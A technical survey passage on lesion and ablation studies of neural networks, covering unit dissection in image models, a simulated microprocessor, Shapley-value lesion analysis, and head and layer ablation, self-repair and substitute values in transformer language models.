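In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined lesions with a systematic way of labelling units. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a place classifier, they marked the parts of many images where the unit was most active and compared these with the parts occupied by objects such as beds or trees. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, and labelled each unit with the object that gave the highest ratio. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only places, such as "airfield" and "runway".

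They measured each class with a test that takes false alarms into account. The network had to tell ski resorts, for example, from all other places, and guessing would score 50%. The four units whose removal did the most harm responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered the score for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger lesions gave very different results depending on the measure:

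| Units removed | Ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units hardly matter for overall accuracy but are essential for recognizing ski resorts, while the reverse is true of the other 492. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units using the training images and tested the lesions on different images, so the effect was not an accident of the images used to choose the units. They repeated the experiment for every class and found that, on average, removing the 20 most important units reduced the score for that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

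These 20 units do not form a module for ski resorts. The layer has 512 units and each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, so a unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes on average. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest labels mattered to many classes. A snow unit is selective for snow rather than for one kind of place, so it could have a clear role and still score low on Morcos and colleagues' index. Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that their results on selectivity for classes might not apply to selectivity for features such as snow.

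The units' labels are less certain than the effects of removing them. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching an object if the overlap was at least 4%, and even the aeroplane unit reached only 9%. Removing the four units showed that the network needed them to recognise ski resorts. A plausible interpretation is that it needed them because they detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and a second experiment supports this. Bau and colleagues altered photographs very slightly to make the network misclassify them. When the network classified an altered ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas.

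Bau and colleagues also removed units from networks that create images. A unit in such a network acts before the image exists, so it cannot be detecting a tree. It may help to draw the tree, or it may only tend to be active when other units draw it. *GAN Dissection* (2018) had tested this on a network that makes pictures of churches. Removing more of the tree units shrank the trees further but left the buildings in place. Over 10,000 images, Bau and colleagues found that removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. Where a tree disappeared, the network drew the wall and windows that would have been behind it.

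Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have helped to draw trees. Bau and colleagues then did the opposite of a lesion and forced 20 door units to be highly active at chosen places in the picture. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the rest of the network is drawing at that spot.

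### Training without selective units

Zhou, Bau and their colleagues had shown that trained networks depend on some of their selective units. But a network might depend on them only because it happened to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't settle this, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the error that rewarded or penalised selectivity:

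loss = usual error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In one residual network, which recognised 51.6% of images with normal training, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy to 53.6% while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy was still about normal at a selectivity of 0.12, but declined below about 0.10. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the mildest setting, and reduced it to about 25% at the strongest. In a second network, trained on different images, accuracy fell by only about 2% when average selectivity was close to zero.

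Training with the penalty might have spread the same preference over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the greatest selectivity. They found that its selectivity also declined as the penalty increased, although it always remained higher than that of single units.

This is consistent with the losses that Zhou and Bau found. A network trained in the usual way may need its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, even if another network learns to recognise them without one. Removing the unit can reveal only the first network's dependence on it, just as removing a hidden unit from one exclusive-or network gives no information about the other design. Leavitt and Morcos tested only image classifiers and measured only selectivity for whole classes, so their results do not show that a network could do without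 units for features such as snow. They also studied networks that had finished training, whereas *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) examines the role of selective units during training.

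## Lesion methods tested on systems whose workings are known, 2003 to 2022

Nobody knew in advance what the units of these image classifiers did, so a researcher who drew the wrong conclusion from a lesion might never find out. A ground-truth test can expose such mistakes. Researchers apply a method to a system they already understand, or can check by other means, and see whether the method gives the right answer. The exclusive-or network has been the test system in this report, but it has only two hidden units. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor with thousands of parts.

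### The Donkey Kong transistor

They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Electrical engineers know exactly how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores of one byte each). It may then write the result back to memory before fetching the next instruction. A successful method should lead a researcher towards this description.

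Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The simulation built from these connections could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game still started.

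Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two games. A researcher could call a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Together with one whose loss stopped only Space Invaders, it would make a perfect double dissociation. The simulated chip involves no randomness, so repeating the lesions would give the same results.

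Jonas and Kording called this interpretation "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use, so none is specific to a game. Adding 1 and 1 in binary gives 0 and carries 1 to the next column. Suppose a lesion stops the carry in one column and, of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs that carry when it starts. The lesion would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two, but it would also stop any fourth game that needed the same carry.

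The lesions correctly showed only that Donkey Kong can't start without that transistor. The mistake is to name a part after the task that damaging it disrupts. Medler and colleagues had found the same problem in a trained network, where the deficits caused by damaging certain units made them look like "rule units", though they actually represented single bits of the input.

Jonas and Kording thought simpler tasks would have helped. If the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions could have shown which transistors that operation needed. Starting a game involves many operations at once and is a very incomplete test of the chip. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so some of the 1,565 apparently harmless transistors may matter only later in a game. Others may be needed only for instructions that these games don't use, or may have a substitute elsewhere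 on the chip.

Recording was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The five they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness, although a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors.

### How far the chip resembles a network

Jonas and Kording agree that one should be cautious about generalising from a chip to a brain. Brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers, they have much more redundancy, and a typical nerve cell has far more inputs than a transistor. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor, it behaves predictably, and an experimenter can reach every part. If a method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it more on a brain. In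 *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, on his website, Jonas describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such methods provide.

The argument is convincing about how researchers label parts, but weaker for other uses of lesions. Removing almost any unit from a trained network changes its score only slightly, while 44% of the chip's transistors were essential to all three games. A game also either starts or doesn't, so the experiment had no equivalent of a partial deficit and provides little evidence about graceful degradation or the comparisons of severity that connectionists relied on.

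Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an engineer can describe a processor as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. The same is true of many trained networks. A method that fails to recover the chip's hierarchy might therefore still explain a system organised differently. A Donkey Kong transistor would be no more plausible there, though, because a system without modules is no more likely than the chip to have a separate part for each task.

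### Two units that can replace each other

Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor, but always one at a time. Single lesions, however many, do not reveal the role of units that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network can do a task with either of two units, A and B. It scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

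The digit network that Richard Meyes and colleagues studied contained a similar pair of units. Even without redundancy, a single lesion may reveal little, because other components may change their behaviour after the damage.

Testing every pair of units would expose A and B, but it would miss three units that can all replace one another. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. One way to summarize the results of so many lesions comes from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. Because this amount depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value is its average over all possible orders.

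For a network, the members are its units and the earnings are its performance. If v(S) is the score when only the units in set S are intact, the Shapley value of unit i among n units is

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers all n! orders, and S contains the units that come before i in each order. Units A and B have only two orders. In each, the first unit raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so A and B each have a Shapley value of ½.

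Three properties make this a reasonable way to divide credit among units. Two interchangeable units get the same value, a unit that never changes the score gets 0, and the values add up to the intact network's score if the network scores 0 with all its units removed. The deficits from single lesions need not add up to that score. For A and B they add up to 0, although the two units together account for the whole score.

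The Shapley value also hides something, as a comparison of three simple networks shows:

| How A and B work | Score with A alone | Score with B alone | Score with both | Cost of removing A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Each does half the work | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

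The Shapley value is the same in all three, so it can't distinguish a backup from an indispensable partner. To distinguish them, the last column gives the pair's joint contribution minus what each unit contributes when the other is missing. If either unit alone is enough, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. A positive number means the units contribute more together than separately.

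### The cost of testing every combination

Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues (2004) noted in *Causal localization of neural function* that most lesion studies in neuroscience used single lesions. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) studied networks that controlled virtual creatures and had evolved by a simulated form of natural selection. They assigned each unit a contribution, chosen to predict as accurately as possible how the network would perform after several lesions at once. These predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions.

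This method chose contribution values by how well they predicted the effects of damage. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which used the Shapley value instead. The method was tested on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that had temporarily deactivated parts of an animal's brain.

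An exact calculation requires the score for every combination of intact and damaged units. A system of n units has 2ⁿ combinations, so eight units have 256 and 19 have 524,288. For the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the number has 1,057 digits. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, which applies the method to genes, acknowledges that researchers can hardly ever test every combination.

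One way round this is to measure some combinations and predict the rest. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) did this in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, using data from a small worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists had destroyed various combinations of eight pairs of its nerve cells with a laser and tested how well it moved towards four attractive chemicals. They had results for 31 of the 256 combinations, and Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict the other 225. On measured results it had not seen, the program explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical. Kaufman and colleagues argue that errors in individual predictions tend to cancel in the average, but this requires the predictions not to be consistently too high or too low.

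The pair with the largest contribution, ASE, was also the most important in the original study. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average the worm moved towards the chemicals more successfully without it. Later experiments by other researchers had shown that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic substances, which gives the method some independent support, though only for the direction of the effect and not its size.

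The other way is to sample. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to cases where researchers lack the complete set of scores, and later work estimated Shapley values from randomly chosen orders. For units A and B, each random order gives A a contribution of either 0 or 1. A's average contribution over 1,000 orders would typically be within about 0.016 of the true value of ½. Sampling is less reliable for a unit that contributes a lot, but only in rare combinations, because the chosen orders may miss those combinations.

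### An evolved player of Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a network small enough to examine closely. The network played Space Invaders, a game of moving a cannon to shoot descending aliens and avoid their fire. A separate network compressed each screen into six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two successive frames, to capture which way the shots were moving, and output one of six actions.

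Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the player's connections rather than designing them, using a program that repeatedly changed a population of networks and kept the ones that scored best. The chosen network had 19 units and 51 connections, and scored 337 on average. Random actions scored 148, and the same network with its weights shuffled scored 129, so the evolved connections helped. But the network was still a weak player, since people average 1,652.

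For each single lesion, Fakhar and Hilgetag ran 512 trials of 16 games. For the combined lesions, they sampled 1,000 orders of the units and 1,000 of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations. Under both methods, most parts contributed little, but the results differed for some of the most important ones. Input units −1 and −9 ranked highest under single lesions, while the top unit under combined lesions was unit 0, which had seemed almost irrelevant when lesioned alone.

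| Part | Removed alone | Average over combined lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 0, with all 11 of its connections | Little effect | Most important unit |
| Connection from unit 0 to itself | Most harmful single cut | Most important connection |
| Connection from input −4 to unit 0 | Little effect | Removing it improved the score |

In the first two rows, cutting one of unit 0's connections did great harm, but removing the whole unit, including that connection, did almost none. Unit 0 is the output for taking no action. Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut this inhibitory connection, unit 0's activity often exceeded that of the other outputs, and the player stood still. When they also cut the connection from input −4, unit 0 was no longer too active and the player recovered.

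A second lesion can therefore repair the damage done by the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s. It follows from the two connections alone if 1 means that the network plays and 0 means that it freezes:

| Intact connections | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Inhibitory connection only | 1 |
| Connection from input −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

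Adding the inhibitory connection changes nothing if it comes first and raises the score by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½. Adding the connection from input −4 lowers the score by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its value is −½. These signs match the ones in the full network. Single lesions miss the harmful effect of the connection from input −4 because the inhibitory connection always cancels it in the intact network.

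This explains the connections well, but not the importance of unit 0 itself. Removing the unit cuts both connections together, which should leave the player unharmed, as it did when nothing else was missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the unit's high rank to its inhibitory connection, but the rank came from lesions of whole units, which never cut that connection while unit 0 was still working and receiving input −4. Something else must have made unit 0 useful when other units were missing.

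Single and combined lesions measure different things. If units are added in random order, an average of nine of the other 18 are missing when a given unit joins. The Shapley value therefore reflects a unit's contribution to many badly damaged networks as well as to the nearly intact one. A single lesion correctly shows that the working player would lose very little without unit 0, but single lesions are the wrong tool for dividing credit for the score among all the units.

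Agreement with another method also did not guarantee that a ranking was correct. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the units' activities. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, which seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions. But the Shapley values showed no relationship to the changes in correlation. The changes in correlation and in score came from the same single lesions, so both missed effects that appear only when several units are lesioned together.

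Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions, together with other evidence, to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map functions. They also stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. A Shapley analysis of the MOS 6502 could account for backups among its transistors, but it would not reveal that one of them carries a digit. To explain unit 0, they had to examine its connections and record its activity. They analysed only one evolved network, so other networks may not contain the same arrangement.

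Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the method from small networks to systems as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. They measured each component's contribution to every part of the output separately, whereas the Space Invaders study had used only the final score.

### Damage to one half or to both

Inferring a backup from a lesion that does little harm can also be a mistake. In the 1950s, the surgeon William Scoville removed the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, suffered profound memory loss, whereas patients who lost tissue on only one side had much milder problems. One possible explanation is that each side stores a copy of the other's information.

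Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013), in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, tested this idea with a version of the hub network that Lambon Ralph and colleagues had damaged to imitate two diseases. They divided the hub into two halves, with many connections within each half and few between them. After training ten networks on 48 objects, they cut a given share of the connections in both halves, or twice that share in only one half, so that the total damage was about equal. Damaging both halves impaired the networks' ability to name pictures and match words to them far more than damaging one. Even destroying one half completely had a relatively small effect, especially after some retraining.

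To find out why, they used a simpler network in which activity passed through the two halves only once. Matching a word to a picture depends on the two producing similar patterns in the hub, which Schapiro and colleagues measured with the cosine. Cutting connections distorts these patterns. If a fraction R of the connections into one half remains, the cosine for that half falls to about R times its original value. Cutting connections also weakens the signals, so a damaged half has less influence on the overall cosine. With fractions L and R remaining on the left and right, and a cosine of 1 before the damage, the result is

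cosine = (L × L + R × R) / (L + R)

In each product, one factor is the similarity that survives in that half, and the other is the half's influence on the total. The equation gives these results for equal amounts of damage:

| Share of all connections cut | Both halves damaged equally | One half damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

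When only one half is damaged, the cosine falls to a low of about 0.83, when 59% of the connections into that half are gone. With further damage it rises again, because the damaged half's signals become so weak that they interfere less and less with the intact half. When both halves have the same damage, neither outweighs the other, and the cosine keeps falling.

The intact half can take over only because damage makes the other half's signals weaker as well as less accurate. If a damaged half kept its full influence, the overall cosine would be the average of L and R, which depends only on the total damage, so damage to one half would be just as harmful as the same amount spread over both.

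The equation describes average similarity in the simpler network, not the number of correct answers. In the full network, distorted activity also circulates within the damaged half, which makes any lesion more harmful. But because few connections link the halves, most of the distortion stays in that half, and damage to one half is still much less harmful than damage to both.

Schapiro and colleagues also checked whether the halves duplicated each other. In the simpler network, the division into halves made no difference to training, so units with similar roles were as likely to be in the same half as in different ones. The researchers then left some units out of their measurements of the intact network, either all from one half or an equal share from each. The results did not differ reliably between these two cases, and the same was true of the full network. Extra redundancy between the halves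 therefore did not explain the result, although the researchers do not rule it out in real brains.

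## Removing heads and layers from transformers, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, researchers began to publish lesion studies of transformers, the networks behind language models and modern translation systems. Many of the lesions did surprisingly little harm, possibly because the missing part had done very little, another part did the same job, or later parts changed their output in response to the loss. Some lesions did more harm than the loss of the part could explain, because of what the researchers put in its place.

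### Heads, layers and a running sum

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head weights other tokens and copies information from them into the current token's stream accordingly. The feed-forward layer contains ordinary hidden units and processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is assigned about 2.7 times the probability of coming next.

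If a researcher removes a head, the rest of the sum still reaches the output, as it did when Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from residual networks.

### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained English-to-French translation model. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 96 heads, and setting any one of them to zero lowered the score by at most 0.53 points. Only eight of these removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of the eight raised it.

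They then removed all but one head in a layer. For most layers, the model did about as well with only the layer's best head, but its translation score fell by 13.56 points when they did this to one layer that passes information from the English sentence to the French one.

When Michel and colleagues removed heads together from across the whole translation model, starting with the least important, they could remove only about 20% before the translations became noticeably worse. The limit was about 40% for BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond these limits, both models' scores dropped sharply. A model may do without any one of several heads but still need some of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of the heads were useless. The same difficulty had led earlier researchers to use Shapley values.

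To decide which heads to remove first, Michel and colleagues used a measure much like Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, with L for the error and ξₕ for the dial on head h:

importance of head h = average of |∂L/∂ξₕ| over many examples

Taking the absolute value keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it does harm. In a smaller translation model, they repeated the removals at different stages of training. After one or two passes through the training data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

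Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further with models that translated English into Russian. They removed 38 of one encoder's 48 heads, and the model's BLEU score fell by only 0.15 points. In a second model, trained on film and television subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 and the score fell by 0.25 points. But they kept training the encoder as they removed its heads. They gave each head a gate and added a penalty for open gates to the training error, so the encoder could learn to work with fewer heads. Some of the remaining heads took on extra functions. Voita and colleagues therefore measured how few heads an encoder needs if it can adapt, while Michel and colleagues had tested how many could be removed from a finished model.

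Before removing any heads, Voita and colleagues looked for ones with recognisable roles. Some nearly always attended to the next or previous token, some linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed the heads with these roles last, and an encoder pruned to 17 heads still had heads in every role. This is better evidence of what a head does than the deficit caused by removing it, because the researchers identified the roles in the intact model.

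Voita and colleagues cut a model from 144 attention heads to 26, removing heads from all three kinds of attention, and its score fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A new model with 26 heads, trained from scratch, reached only 28.41. Extra heads may therefore help during training even if the finished model can do without them.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests one reason why so many heads are dispensable. It reports removing heads from a simplified attention model that had to detect a known number of features. A model with H heads and F features to detect could lose about H − F heads without much harm. With 12 heads and four features, for example, it could lose about eight. Nobody has a comparable count of features for a real language model, so the formula can't predict how many of its heads are spare.

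### Whole layers and single weights

Removing whole layers gives a similar contrast between single and combined lesions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a task of choosing between two names. The model still did the task well when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed every feed-forward layer after the first.

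Late attention layers can be dispensable even when many are ablated together. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replaced the output of every attention layer after a certain point in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL with constants at the last token of the text. The model's predictions hardly changed if they started after about layer 35. By then, the last token's residual stream evidently contained nearly everything the model needed from the earlier words. This is a milder lesion than removing the layers completely, because the feed-forward layers were still working and Li and Janson had trained the constants to preserve the model's predictions.

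Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single weight, which they called a "super weight", can wreck a language model with billions of weights. This doesn't contradict the results for heads, because the number of weights removed is a poor measure of the damage. In Le Cun and colleagues' formula, a weight's importance depends on its size and on the curvature of the error, so one weight can matter more than thousands of others.

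Super weights lie in the part of a feed-forward layer that writes its output to the residual stream. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they contain the model's abilities. The experimenters trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights while keeping all the others fixed, and the training failed, as the title indicates. A model may therefore depend on certain weights even if it can't learn a new task by changing only those weights.

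### The problem of the substitute value

The next layer takes a number from every component, so a researcher who removes one has to supply a substitute. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. Later components may rely on the missing one's usual output, and they may never have received a zero from it in training.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can do harm. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component provided about the input. "Spoofing" is harm from the substitute itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may conflict with what other components provide. The measured deficit includes both, although only deletion reflects what the component contributes.

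There are four common substitutes for a component's output A(x) on an input x:

- **Zero ablation** uses 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average of A over a chosen set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses A(x′), the component's output on another input x′, drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model, on average over the task:

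a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(prediction with A set to a, intact prediction)

The choice can matter a lot, as in this small example. Suppose component h always outputs 5, while component g outputs +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The right answer is "yes" for half the inputs and "no" for the other half. The network outputs "yes" if h + g exceeds 5 and "no" otherwise, so it is always right.

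Setting h to zero reduces the sum to 1 or −1, so the network always outputs "no" and is wrong half the time. Zero ablation therefore makes h look essential. Mean ablation makes it look irrelevant, because h is always 5 and setting it to its mean changes nothing. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The network relies on the constant 5, but h provides no information about which answer is right.

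Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. Suppose another network has a component k that outputs 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and a later unit fires if k exceeds 0.5. The mean of k is 1, so mean ablation makes the unit fire on every input, whereas zero ablation only makes it miss the one input in ten on which it should fire. Morcos and colleagues had found that mean ablation was also more damaging in image classifiers, where many filters are inactive most of the time.

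| Component | Errors: zero | Errors: mean | Errors: resample | Errors: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, always 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k, usually 0 | 10% | 90% | 18% | 10% |

The last row also shows why no constant or randomly drawn value can do less harm than the optimal constant. Resampling k gives 0 with probability 0.9, which causes 10% errors, and 10 with probability 0.1, which causes 90% errors. The average error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. All the methods in the table remove the same information about the input, so any errors beyond the optimal 10% must come from the substituted value.

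*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study used zero ablation on language models trained to reason, and took a large loss as evidence only that the model needs the head when nothing replaces it.

The average also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' task mentioned one name twice, and the model used the repetition to find the answer. An average over these sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with three different names. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because its constant can preserve anything that is true of every input in the task.

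### How much of the deficit is disturbance

Li and Janson used Wang and colleagues' task to compare the methods on every attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. They measured how far each ablation moved the predictions from those of the intact model. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Most of the sentence stays the same, so the substitute output should conflict less with the rest of the model.

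| Substitute | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation on ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the loss under zero ablation therefore came from setting the output to zero, not from the missing information. The true share may be higher, because Li and Janson searched for each constant by gradual adjustment and may have missed a better one, and because even the best constant can disturb the model a little. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

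The choice of substitute also affects the study of circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. Li and Janson looked for the best circuits with 1,000 connections. When they used optimal ablation on the rest of the model, the loss was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. A circuit can therefore seem inadequate because the substitutes outside it disrupt its computation.

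In experiments on factual recall, researchers disturb the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restore the output of a few layers to see which ones bring back the answer. When Li and Janson disturbed the subject with random noise, restoring the most effective group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. When they used an optimal constant instead of noise, the best group recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups in the middle of the model fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant showed more clearly which layers mattered, but that doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate.

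### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 small supply the missing name at the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that accounted for most of the model's performance on the task. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To find the name movers, they changed only what each head sent directly to the output, without letting the change affect other heads.

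They then removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation, and expected the circuit to fail, but the difference between the two logits fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. In the intact model, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly followed the repeated name. A researcher who saw only the 5% drop might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

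The backup heads also show that a circuit can do a task alone and still be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one may reproduce the model's performance perfectly but explain only half of how the model can do it. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, to see whether the effect was the same. It was for randomly chosen heads. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, they found some for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so their circuit was incomplete by this test.

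They suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-2 small.

### When the direct effect exceeds the loss

The name movers had a large effect on the output, but removing them caused only a small loss. This is possible because a component can affect a logit both directly, by what it adds to the logit through the running sum, and indirectly, because later components read that sum and respond to what the component added.

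Let D be a component's direct effect on the right answer's logit and R the total direct effect of all later components. Earlier components contribute c, which the lesion can't change. Suppose that the substitute has no direct effect and the model's final rescaling stays the same. If the later components contribute R′ after the lesion, then

logit before = c + D + R

logit after = c + R′

loss = D − (R′ − R)

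The direct effect therefore exceeds the drop in the logit whenever the later components contribute more after the lesion than before. Researchers call this increase, R′ − R, self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, without any change to the weights.

Self-repair can come from a later component that takes over the job or from one that had been working against the removed component. The second process is called anti-erasure. Both can produce exactly the same deficit:

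| | Removed component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup: after removal | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure: intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Erasure: after removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.3 in both cases. In the first, a spare component has started working. In the second, the later component has lost the signal it was cancelling, and nothing has replaced the removed component. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know what the later component did before the lesion.

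McGrath and colleagues found two processes that compensate for an ablated layer in Chinchilla 7B. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs from other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

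Conversely, some early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them caused large losses because later layers depended on their output. Neither measure fully captures a component's importance, since the direct effect excludes what the component does through others, and the loss includes how the remaining components respond to the removal.

### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is removed. Using resample ablation on several models, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

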